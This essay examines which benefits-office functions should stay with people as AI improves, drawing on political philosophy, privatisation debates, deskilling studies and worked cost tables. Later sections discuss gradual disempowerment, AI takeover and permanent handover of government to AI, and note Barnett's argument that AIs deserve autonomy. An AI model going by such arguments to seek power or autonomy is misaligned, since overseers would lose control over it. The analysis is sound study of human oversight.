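But people delegate moral judgement to each other all the time. Claimants don't rule on their own appeals, and most voters have never drafted an eligibility rule. If delegation destroys the subject who judges, it is unclear why delegating to a tribunal does no harm. Torrecilla Pinero could reply that in a tribunal a person is still judging. This answers the objection, but the argument then depends entirely on the axiom that separates persons from things and on the assumption that every AI system will be a thing. Someone who thinks a future AI could be a person will reject that assumption, and the other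 axioms won't persuade them otherwise.

Another part of his argument doesn't depend on the axioms. He thinks education determines whether a society produces people capable of judgement, and officers who never decide a case could plausibly lose that ability. Better machines would make this worse, because officers would have even less reason to practise. But this worry is about the officers, and the office could address it with training or with the sample of cases that Robbins's argument calls for.

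### Evidence for a permanent lack

No performance test could show that machines will always lack judgement or moral motives. If software decided 10,000 hardship requests as well as the best officers, Weizenbaum's defenders could still say that it had reached the right answers on the wrong basis. Better machines therefore can't refute a line drawn on these grounds. But the machines' record gives doubters no evidence for the line either, so its defenders have to persuade them by philosophical argument alone.

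Evidence about how a system works is more promising. *Agency and Architectural Limits* argues that a norm governs a system only if the norm can stop it outright, however much the system would gain by continuing, and that norms can't stop optimising systems in this way. Engineers can examine this claim, but it concerns one type of design, and they could build another. Some people might also fail the test, such as an officer who refuses a bribe of £50 but would take £5 million.

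Sparrow's condition depends on suffering, and there is no agreed test for suffering in machines. Champagne and Tonkens point out that his problem arises only for a robot that is advanced enough to make its own choices but not to feel pain or pleasure. If AI systems turned out to suffer, a court could punish one, which would close the responsibility gap but create a new moral problem.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that useful military robots would need to respond appropriately when people blame them. Being answerable has several parts. Engineers and legislators could make it possible for a system to explain its decision, change its behaviour after criticism and pay compensation. Whether it could ever mind being blamed is a separate question. Minding blame is the best candidate for something machines will always lack, but officials don't always have much at stake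 either, since an officer who wrongly refuses someone a boiler will usually keep her job and have heating at home.

### The functions each line would exclude

| Proposed line | Functions kept for people | If machines become much more capable |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing needs human judgement (Weizenbaum) | Four: 3 to 6 | Holds if their intelligence stays alien to ours |
| Someone must be responsible (Sparrow) | None as stated. If extended to lost income, any function given to a system nobody controls | The gap widens, but a person can still agree to answer |
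| Decisions need the right motives (Purves and colleagues) | Life-threatening cases in 3 and 4. If extended to all moral decisions, four: 3 to 6 | The lack remains, but better results can outweigh it |
| Machines may only describe (Robbins) | Four: 3, 5, 6 and the rulings in 4 | Weakens if they can show their real reasons |
| Moral judgement is personal (Torrecilla Pinero) | Four: 3 to 6 | Holds for anyone who accepts that machines are things |

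Four of the five lines can keep functions 3 to 6 for people, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because all four start from the same contrast between calculation and judgement. Courts use a similar contrast to decide which powers an official may not sub-delegate. If a language model that weighs a pensioner's letter exercises judgement in every sense that matters to her, all four lines are in doubt.

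## Lines based on who is entitled to decide

A machine could exercise judgement in every sense that matters to the pensioner and still have no right to decide her case. People already accept that being good at a decision doesn't entitle someone to make it. A matchmaker with an excellent record may not marry someone off without their agreement, and a foreign government may not take over a badly run country because it would govern better. If some functions belong to particular people in this way, improvements in machines don't weaken those people's claim to perform them.

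### Acts that nobody else can perform

Some acts become different acts when someone else performs them. If an assistant sends a man's sister an apology in his name without telling him, she has a kind letter but no apology from her brother. He could make the letter his own by reading it, agreeing with it and signing it. He can therefore leave the wording to a person or a machine, but he has to be sorry himself.

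Promising is more flexible. For example, a lawyer with authority to settle a dispute can commit a client to pay £5,000 on terms the client never saw. Voting falls in between. British voters who can't get to a polling station may appoint a proxy, but the law limits how many people each proxy can vote for. The promise counts as the client's, and the vote as the voter's, because they authorised someone to act for them. Predicting someone's choice correctly doesn't confer that authority. If software predicted every citizen's vote perfectly and the government cancelled the election, the party that would have won would take office without anyone having voted for it.

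Some public acts resemble the apology. In 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, apologised in Parliament for the killing of unarmed civilians by British soldiers in Londonderry in 1972. A machine could have written his speech, but only someone entitled to speak for the state could have made it the state's apology. A jury's verdict is similar if its purpose is to give the judgement of fellow citizens. Replacing the verdict with a perfect forecast of it would then be as odd as it was in the case of the cancelled election.

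None of the benefits office's six functions is such a clear case. Nobody minds who opens the post or adds up the rent, as long as the result is right. An appeal comes closer if part of its purpose is for the community to give the claimant a hearing, and so does rule-writing if part of its purpose is for citizens to govern themselves. Anyone who wants to reserve either function for people has to show that it has that purpose and that a machine can't serve it.

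### Rousseau and Mill on giving power away

Locke denied that legislators may pass on their power, but his argument leaves the people free to choose new legislators. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau set a limit on the people themselves. He defined sovereignty as the exercise of the general will, roughly what citizens want for their common good. He thought a people can hand its power to someone else, but not its will. A ruler may happen to want what the people want today, but nothing guarantees that they will agree tomorrow. Rousseau therefore thought that a people that simply promises to obey gives up its own will and ceases to be a people.

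This line reserves fewer decisions for people than it seems to. Rousseau thought that citizens must make the laws, which are general, but that a government may apply them to particular cases, as long as the citizens can take its powers back. Under this division, software could decide hardship requests and even hear appeals, but could not enact the eligibility rules. This is nearly the reverse of the European laws on automated decisions, which protect people in individual cases and largely do not cover who writes the rules.

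Rousseau described an ideal lawgiver, a superior intelligence that would understand every human passion without feeling any. But this lawgiver could only propose laws, and the citizens would still have to vote on them. Rousseau was also much stricter than modern democracies. He thought the English were free only while they were electing members of Parliament, so anyone who accepts his whole argument has to reject elected legislatures as well as artificial ones.

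John Stuart Mill, who defended elected legislatures, proposed a similar division of labour in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). An expert commission would contribute intelligence by drafting bills, and Parliament would contribute will by passing them, rejecting them or sending them back, but could not rewrite them.

In the same book, Mill considered the old claim that rule by a good despot would be the best form of government. He objected that even if the despot made no serious mistakes, people with no say in their affairs would stop thinking about them and lose the ability to manage them. His objection would apply to an excellent AI ruler too, but it depends on a prediction that may be wrong, since people freed from politics might use their minds just as vigorously on science or music.

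Mill's better-known argument, in *On Liberty* (1859), concerns a man who sells himself into slavery. Other people normally respect a man's choices because they respect his liberty, but this choice gives up all future use of that liberty, so the usual reason doesn't apply. Mill concluded that freedom can't include the freedom "not to be free". An employee also takes orders, but he can resign. The argument therefore rules out arrangements that nobody can leave, but it is compatible with a great deal of delegation to a machine that people can dismiss.

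### Private contractors and the state's own software

Philosophers have had a closely related dispute about private companies that do the state's work. In *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), the legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argued that private parties can't carry out some government decisions at all. They discuss prisons and mercenaries. A company's guard who locks up a prisoner does what the court ordered, but in their view he only conforms to the order and does not execute it on the state's behalf, so the imprisonment fails to express the public's condemnation of the crime, which is part of what justifies the punishment.

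On their account, the guard differs from a public official because officials belong to a practice in which they defer to the state's view of the public interest and politicians guide them as they work, while a contractor has only a contract to follow. Dorfman and Harel (2015) add in *Against Privatization as Such* that privatisation cuts the link between citizens and decision-making, which erodes citizens' sense of sharing responsibility for what the state does.

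Chiara Cordelli's *The Privatized State* (2020) focuses on discretion. A firm that runs a job centre can't only follow instructions, because it also has to decide whether a claimant has tried hard enough to find work. Cordelli, in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, holds that no private person has the standing to settle other people's rights, however wise they are. Citizens who depend on the firm's discretion are subject to a private will, and public institutions exist to prevent this.

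Other scholars doubt that arguments like these can prove so much. In *Debating privatization*, the philosopher Joseph Heath calls them "industrial strength" and thinks a reasonable person would find some privatisations good, some bad and many in between. Alexander Volokh (2024), reviewing Cordelli's book and a later one by Dorfman and Harel, considers the two books the most sophisticated attempts at such arguments so far, but complains that many supposedly fundamental critiques of privatisation are not about privatisation.

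State-owned software shows why that complaint matters. Suppose the benefits office trains its own model and runs it on its own computers. The model has no shareholders, and it may defer to the state better than officials do, since a minister could change a policy in the morning and have every decision follow it by the afternoon. When the model applies fixed rules, it seems to carry out the state's decision just as a traffic light does. Objections to private ownership or divided loyalty wouldn't apply to this model.

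Cordelli's point about discretion might apply to software. If the software decides that a pensioner's pneumonia justifies an exception, no public official has considered her case, even though no private firm has imposed its will on anyone. The office could reply that a statute authorised the software, just as statutes authorise officials. To reject this reply, Cordelli's supporters need the further premise that only a person holding an office can judge on the public's behalf, which the argument about contractors doesn't establish.

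In practice, most governments buy their AI systems, so the original argument still applies widely. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use a tool built with Google's technology to draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs the draft or, if they disagree, revises it. The department investigates the discrepancy after a revision, so a busy referee has a reason to agree with the draft. If most referees do, a company's choices in training its model may influence what counts as misconduct at work across the state.

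### Government that citizens can't follow

The philosopher David Estlund answers anyone who claims power because they know best with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapted this debate about rule by experts to "algocracy", his term for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people can take part. He argued that a public decision is legitimate only if people can participate in and understand the procedure behind it. Complex algorithms reduce both, so relying on them threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

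Danaher was pessimistic about remedies. He thought banning such systems would mean giving up real benefits, and he doubted that human reviewers, or technology to help people keep up with the machines, would be enough.

Danaher's requirement of understanding is too demanding if it applies to every citizen. Few people could explain how their income tax works, but that doesn't make the tax illegitimate. A more plausible requirement is that some accountable people understand the procedure and that anyone can challenge it, which better explanations from the machine would make easier. But even a perfectly clear explanation of a decision doesn't let anyone participate in making it. Danaher's argument also doesn't settle how much participation each function needs. Claimants, for example, have never taken part in computing their entitlements, except by supplying the facts.

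### Someone who grasps what is at stake

The philosopher Christine Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, defends a right to a human decision in at least some very high-stakes cases. Her examples include a life sentence and an insurer's refusal to cover a life-saving treatment. She thinks the person affected deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for that particular life, endorses it, and communicates it. She holds that this is true even if human experts would agree with everything the AI decided.

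Susienka bases her argument on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as persons. A judge owes this respect to a defendant, and a doctor owes it to a patient, because of their relationship. A judge who merely reads out a sentence chosen by a machine has not taken up that responsibility, even if someone else would be liable for a mistake. She thinks people who outsource such decisions also diminish themselves, because they stop exercising responsibility for their own society.

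Part of her argument is about what machines lack, such as self-consciousness and shared vulnerability. But she adds that even if an AI system could bear the moral weight of a decision, that wouldn't settle whether people should pass that weight to something that doesn't have the same relationships with them. This second point could hold however much the machine improves. A kind stranger can't fulfil a father's duty to visit his daughter in hospital, and a judge's duty to a defendant might be similar.

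The comparison with the father is weaker for officials. A claimant has no relationship with the officer who handles her file, and another officer could take over without wronging her. Any obligation to her belongs to the office as an institution. Susienka would have to explain why an institution can meet its obligation through any of 50 officers but not through its software, and her answer would have to depend on what an officer can feel or understand.

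Many human decisions would also fail Susienka's standard. An officer who approves 600 refusals a day bears no moral weight for any of them, and Susienka doubts that people who review AI output would often overrule it. The standard therefore requires a person to give each case time and attention. If the office can do that for only a few cases, it should choose the gravest, such as an appeal by someone with no other income. Susienka thinks the public should decide together which cases qualify.

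Pope Leo XIV (2026) drew a line on similar grounds in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address at the Vatican on 30 October to a meeting about the future of AI. Participants included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark. His third point, as translated in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, was that "certain decisions must never be delegated". He warned that a person on a target list or in a border control database may be reduced to a data point, and said that people must always exercise real, well-informed and responsible oversight when a decision concerns someone's life or freedom, or the use of force.

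The Pope's rule is milder than the sentence that introduces it. Someone who delegates a decision can still oversee it, so the rule might permit a human on the loop. The Italian text uses *controllo*, which can mean either checking or control, and governments have argued for years about that difference in relation to weapons. The Pope was clearer about weapons themselves, and encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

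The rule's scope is also unclear. A decision about a pensioner's heating in January could concern her life. Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI* quotes an August speech in which Leo told scholars of public administration that machines were already making decisions "concerning human life". His reason, that people are more than data, doesn't depend on the machine's accuracy.

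### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) examines four possible justifications for such a right and rejects them all as general grounds: the overall accuracy of decisions, the affected person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and the wider effects on society. Susienka, however, cites Huq as an advocate of the right.

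On accuracy, Huq gave examples of people making things worse. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. It went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. Another example involved no AI. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and in some places nearly doubled.

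Huq's reply about dignity is the most direct challenge to Susienka. A human hearing can be humiliating, because a powerful stranger examines a person's failings, perhaps in public, and may dislike her. A machine that doesn't judge her character might leave her dignity more intact. He also argued that hoping for mercy doesn't entitle anyone to a human decision-maker, because nobody has a right to mercy. He thought any remaining wish to deal with a person might be a matter of taste that the next generation won't share.

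A claimant with embarrassing debts may well prefer to have a machine decide her claim. That is a reason to let her choose, and she can have that choice while keeping a right to a human decision, since people can waive most rights. Choice would not suit every function, however. A defendant who preferred to be sentenced by a machine might still have to face a judge, because the public also has an interest in who punishes people in its name.

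Huq accepts that machines make serious mistakes. A woman in Arkansas lost housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq's remedy is a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision." The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses a version of this, arguing that people should insist on better decisions from both humans and machines.

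This remedy is attractive for functions 1 and 2, where everyone agrees on what a better decision is. It largely doesn't answer the argument from entitlement, as Huq partly concedes. In a footnote, he considers the claim that the state has moral authority over citizens only if they take part in its legal processes. He doesn't find this compelling but admits he has no complete response, because he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate. He was also writing about tools that classify people in large numbers of similar cases, not about machines that make laws.

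### Whether people think a machine's hearing is fair

If people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, their view of AI judges matters whatever philosophers conclude. In two experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that people rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than the same proceedings before a human, a difference they call the human-AI fairness gap. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could interpret. In some circumstances people rated the AI judge's proceedings as no less fair than the human's, so they don't seem to think human judges have an advantage no machine could match.

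In a larger follow-up, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 people to rate decisions about bail, sentencing and arbitration. In some cases a human had decided alone, in others an algorithm had, and in the rest a human had decided after reviewing an algorithm's recommendation. Courts are most likely to adopt the third arrangement. Adding the human reviewer eliminated the gap between evaluations of human and algorithmic decisions, even when the reviewer barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

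The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a bad algorithm look legitimate. Another reading is that people care more about who has the last word than about how much work that person does, much as they accept a minister's decision that officials prepared. The experiments can't show which reading is right. Either way, perceived fairness is a poor basis for a stopping point, because an office could satisfy most of the public with a signature that gives claimants no protection, and opinions may change as AI hearings become familiar.

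### Judging AI judges by their output

Eugene Volokh's *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) takes the opposite position from Susienka, arguing that people should accept an AI judge if it writes good enough opinions, however it produces them. Volokh proposes a competition in which a program and, say, ten average human performers each complete ten tasks, and ten experts rate the results without knowing whose they are. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human in the pool it would replace. For a seat on the Supreme Court, that means the average plausible candidate.

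The panel would judge legal opinions by how persuasive they are. If a program can write a persuasive argument for each possible outcome, it can also pick the outcome with the most persuasive argument. Volokh rejects the objection that a machine can't feel the loss of liberty, because he thinks only the result matters. If readers find a machine's sentencing decisions wiser and more compassionate than a human judge's, he sees no reason to care that the machine has no compassion.

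Persuasive opinions aren't always correct. Skilled advocates can make weak cases sound strong, and a program that gets better at persuasion may also make its mistakes harder for the panel to notice. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects even to a program that always predicts what a good human judge would decide, because it would get its answer from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. That objection is about how the machine works, so it might not apply to a different design.

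Volokh's own proposal leaves more authority with people than its title suggests. Elected politicians, or experts whom voters choose, would select the AI judges and could replace them every three years. He also accepts that people may not want to delegate the decisions that depend most on their deepest values, such as those on abortion or guns. An all-human council could review those decisions, which would leave the AI with about 90% of the chief justice's job.

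If output were all that mattered, there would be no reason to reserve those cases for people when the machine's opinions were more persuasive. Volokh says only that people could reserve them, not that they must. But he describes the decisions as moral or political judgements about what the law should be, which Rousseau would keep for citizens. Volokh also assumes that nobody has handed political offices to AI, and leaves that possibility for "another article".

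### A free vote to hand over power

Suppose that 70% of voters, after a fair campaign, choose to give an AI system lasting control of the government. Someone who defends human rule by appealing to self-government seems to face a contradiction, because respecting the vote would end self-government and blocking it would overrule the people about how they wish to be governed. Dario Amodei faces the same difficulty when he says that society shouldn't trade away its legitimacy, since a free vote normally makes a government legitimate.

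The case for letting people hand decisions to AI is strong when they can reverse the handover. Voters already give power to institutions that don't follow their instructions, such as independent central banks. In 2003 about 64% of voters in Liechtenstein approved a constitution that gave their prince wide powers, including over the dismissal of governments and the choice of judges. In 2012 about 76% rejected a proposal to limit his veto. It would be patronising to tell them they had misunderstood democracy. But their choice was reversible, because the same constitution lets citizens start a process to abolish the monarchy, and the prince can't veto the result.

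Mill's reasoning about selling oneself into slavery applies to a permanent handover, because later voters could not reverse it. This year's vote deserves respect because the people who have to live under a government should be able to choose it. The same reason applies to a vote in 20 years, which a permanent handover would prevent. Many of those later voters are now children or not yet born. Rousseau wrote of slavery that even a man who could give himself away could not give away his children.

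The 30% who voted against the handover also have a complaint, because the majority would have given away the minority's future votes along with its own. A unanimous vote would remove this complaint, but not the one on behalf of later generations.

Supporters of handover can reply that voters often make irreversible decisions. A generation that burns its coal or lets a species die out also binds its descendants without asking them. But those descendants still choose among the options they have left. After a permanent handover, someone else would choose for them, though they might have far more options, for example in health and wealth. People who care only about how well lives go will think this difference unimportant.

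Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, however large the majority. In 2009 the Constitutional Court allowed Germany to ratify the EU's Lisbon Treaty, but held that parliament may not transfer so much power that electing it no longer matters. The judges listed areas where Germans must keep enough room to decide for themselves, including criminal law, the use of force, taxes and spending, and social policy. They looked at the total effect of the transfers, which American judges rarely do. But they also said that the German people could decide to join a European federal state, so the ruling limits what representatives may give away more clearly than it limits what the people may give away.

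Under the principle of self-government, therefore, a vote has the authority to hand over power only if people can take it back. Other considerations might still outweigh this principle. If permanent AI rule were the only way to prevent human extinction, many people would choose it out of necessity, and a vote would add little to the case for it. They would also need very good evidence that there was no other way.

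Voters have to be able to use their right to take power back from an AI system. They could still hold that right in law while the system controlled what they read, or after everyone who knew how to run a ministry had retired. A vote held under those conditions would be weak evidence of what people wanted.

Handover is hardest to oppose when voters appoint an AI system to write the laws for five years, people keep the skills to replace it, and a majority freely renews its term at each election. Rousseau would object that the citizens aren't making their own laws, but he would say the same of any country with a parliament. Mill would worry about the effect on the citizens' minds, but neither he nor Rousseau could say that the citizens had given up the right to govern themselves.

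## Choosing a limit and keeping it: a worked assessment

Voters who can replace an AI lawmaker every five years have handed over lawmaking but still choose who does it. A benefits office could set a similar limit by letting software do anything except decide what software does. Two more familiar proposals base the limit on how much is at stake in each function, or on whether anyone can undo a mistake.

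### Stakes, reversibility and level

A limit based on stakes reserves the gravest decisions for people, but accuracy matters most where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose 1,000 people with heart attacks arrive at a hospital in a year, and nurses would send 40 of them to the wrong queue while a triage system would send 20. Reserving triage for nurses because lives depend on it would put 20 more patients in danger.

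*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on how people might lose control to AI, applies similar reasoning to government. It compares relying on human decisions to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and suggests that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. But like Scott Alexander's case for handover, this assumes people have already established that the AI is aligned. High stakes are a good reason to demand stronger evidence of alignment, since a mistake would do more harm. They can therefore justify a slower handover, but not a permanent refusal.

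A limit based on reversibility lets machines do whatever someone can undo. Tomašev and colleagues recommend tighter control over tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, than over drafting the email. This is sensible for a single task but harder to apply to a benefits decision. The office can reverse a refusal in an afternoon, but a pensioner may already have spent January without heating by the time the arrears are paid in April. Somebody also has to notice the mistake. Tomašev and colleagues treat the difficulty of checking a result as a separate question, but an error that nobody finds is permanent in practice. Steps that are each easy to undo can also add up to one that isn't, as when an office lets its experienced officers retire one at a time.

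A line by level reserves function 6, the choice of what to automate, for people, so that they can take back any other function. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as a loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way to ever restore it. It adds that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. By that definition, software could run functions 1 to 5 without permanently disempowering anyone, as long as people held function 6 and could use it.

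An office needs this line because it can be wrong about any system, even one it has tested for years, and must be able to correct the mistake. This reason still applies to better machines as long as there is a real chance of misjudging them. Someone certain about a system would need a different reason for the line, such as the claim that citizens are entitled to govern themselves.

The line by level is very permissive, however. Software could refuse a claimant, hear her appeal and write the rule she failed to meet, as long as a director could switch it off. The office therefore needs further reasons to choose among the other five functions, and it has to make sure the director can actually switch the software off.

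### Four conditions for taking a function back

An office can take a function back only if someone has the legal right to do it, the knowledge to see when they should, the skill to do the work, and a working alternative to the software.

The office can lose the legal right openly, for example by signing a ten-year contract with a ruinous exit fee. More often it keeps the right but never uses it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. Kokotajlo calls the AI equivalent a decision-handoff, in which AIs in practice make all the important decisions. A director who renews the software every year because the software's own report recommends it is in much the same position as the king.

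The office stops knowing how well the software works when its information comes mainly from the software itself. Complaints are a poor substitute, because claimants who give up after a wrong refusal don't complain. Kulveit and colleagues warn that any human review of complex AI decisions may come to depend on more AI.

Officers lose skill when they stop practising, and the office loses it altogether if nobody trains their successors. This loss can begin before the software works. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment" when firms and individuals stop paying to develop abilities they expect machines to replace. An office that plans to automate hardship requests in two years has little reason to recruit trainees now.

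A working alternative takes staff, money and a procedure that people still know how to follow. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* discusses AIs that take over a society's decisions and later want to return them, perhaps because they can't make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability. It argues this is likely enough that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime. For example, an AI that handles appeals, however honest, can't return them to a tribunal that closed years earlier.

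*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that these losses reinforce each other. When an institution bypasses people because they are slow and expensive, it gets worse at exercising judgement, and eventually nobody has the expertise or standing to contest what the AI decides, even though people still have their votes and formal authority. The paper's argument is about a mechanism, and there is limited evidence that people lose skills in this way.

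### Doctors who got used to help

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

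Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, which is lower than the doctors' unaided rate a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. These results suggest that some trials overstate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with doctors whom AI has already made less careful.

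The fall has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took on many more non-screening patients in the second period. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which may partly reflect a few unusually good months followed by ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, urging caution about blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a search that found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills after using AI.

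A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations at the start and 30.0% at the end. By the end, six were doing worse, five better and two about the same.

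Both results could be right. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would help an office that wants to take a function back. But these doctors had all learned to work without AI, and the Polish ones still did so regularly. Neither study covers an officer who hasn't decided a case for ten years, or a recruit who never has.

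### When people are no longer needed

If an office loses its skills, a ministry can pay to rebuild them, and voters can press the ministry to do so. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) argues that these safeguards could weaken together. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because these systems need them. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did all of this work, that need would disappear, and Kulveit and colleagues think people's deliberate influence would then weaken too.

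The losses could reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI may become richer and spend some of the money on lobbying for looser rules and winning over the public, which lets it replace more people. The state meanwhile collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages, so it has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that can ignore their people because they live on oil revenue.

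Fixing one part can put more strain on another. The state could protect citizens' incomes by taxing AI companies and giving citizens the money, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needs them. The benefits office would pay most of the country, and whoever wrote its eligibility rules would have enormous power.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but their share of influence shrinks. Three weeks before their paper, Barnett (2025) argued in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* that a peaceful loss of relative power need not harm anyone. The landed aristocracy lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution, but many aristocrats stayed comfortable or grew richer, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Barnett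 also thinks sufficiently sophisticated AIs would deserve freedom, so keeping all power for humans would be unfair to them. He repeated the argument on 30 January in a reply to Kulveit and colleagues.

The aristocracy is a fair example of a class that lost power and kept its comforts, but the outcome depended on what those who gained power chose to do. English landowners mostly kept their estates, while Russian ones lost theirs after 1917. Barnett defends only peaceful change, so he excludes cases like Russia's by definition, but people deciding whether to give up power can't rule them out so easily. His argument shows that losing relative power can turn out well and need not be a catastrophe, though it doesn't help people who can no longer object if it turns out badly.

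*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues instead that if AI is aligned, the people who own capital or run governments will have truthful advisers and every reason to stay in charge, so the likelier danger is that a few people end up with all the power. It also suggests that society can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges. The first point would do little to reassure a benefits claimant. The second is reasonable as long as people can still see the problem and act on it, but Kulveit and colleagues expect those abilities to decline.

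Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the resistance, political conflict and reversals that have accompanied earlier technologies. The American state laws that keep AI out of therapy and insurance refusals fit his point. Nobody has measured how strong either kind of feedback is, so the worsening loops are best treated as a serious possibility. That is enough reason for an office to maintain its four conditions while doing so is still easy.

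### Six functions and five questions

Suppose the benefits office is in Britain and has the following figures, which are all invented. For hardship requests and appeals, an error is a result that a panel of experienced people would reverse after re-examining the whole case.

| Function | Cases a year | Staff errors | AI errors | Staff cost per case | AI cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sorting post | 400,000 | 2% | 0.5% | £1 | £0.10 |
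| 2. Computing entitlements | 100,000 | 4% | 0.5% | £12 | £0.20 |
| 3. Hardship requests | 8,000 | 10% | 7% | £40 | £1 |
| 4. Appeals | 2,000 | 8% | 6% | £300 | £5 |
| 5. Writing rules | 12 | No agreed measure | No agreed measure | £20,000 | £500 |
| 6. Choosing what to automate | 3 | No agreed measure | No agreed measure | £30,000 | £500 |

The AI costs less for every function and is more accurate wherever anyone can measure accuracy. An office that looked only at this table would automate the first four functions at once, and probably the rest later.

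Of the five questions, only the one about liability has the same answer for every function. The office has to answer for its decisions whether a person or software makes them, and it can't escape a legal challenge by blaming its supplier. Before it automates anything, including the post, it should therefore name a person with the power to stop the software.

| Function | May the office pass the power on? | Does a law require a human? | Does review of every result help? | Does the reason for automating cover the next function? |
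|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No, spot checks are enough | Yes, the facts settle function 2 as well |
| 2 | Yes | If the claimant asks | No, it adds errors | No, if the reason is that the facts settle the answer |
| 3 | Only under a statute | If the claimant asks, with stricter rules for health data | Hardly, unless officers review only refusals | Yes, if the reason is fewer errors |
| 4 | Only under a statute | If the claimant asks | No, it adds a few errors | Yes, if the reason is better decisions |
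| 5 | Only under a statute | No | Nobody can measure it | Yes, if the reason is better decisions |
| 6 | Probably only under a statute | No | Nobody can measure it | Nothing is left to hand over |

The answers agree on functions 1 and 2. Automating them saves about £1.54 million a year and cuts errors from 12,000 to 2,500. It is lawful, and the office can justify it on the ground that the facts determine the result and anyone can check it, a reason that doesn't extend to hardship requests. Having officers review every entitlement would be a mistake. If they corrected 40% of the software's 500 errors but spoiled 1% of its correct results, errors would rise to about 1,295.

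They also mostly agree on functions 5 and 6, but in favour of keeping them. The laws on automated decisions hardly apply to these functions, and nobody can say what error rate a set of eligibility rules has, but the rule against sub-delegation does apply. If the office let software adopt rules because the software made better ones, the office would have no reason to keep function 6. Keeping both functions also costs little, because software can still draft the rules and elected politicians can decide whether to adopt them. This would save much of the £234,000 that fully automating function 5 would save.

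The answers differ for hardship requests. The AI would make 240 fewer errors a year than the officers, so people like the pensioner with the broken boiler would be better off on average. But the office needs a statute, and if its reason is that the AI makes fewer errors, the same reason applies to appeals. Having an officer check every result would barely reduce errors. If the officer corrected 40% of errors but spoiled 3% of sound results, the yearly total would fall from 560 to 559.

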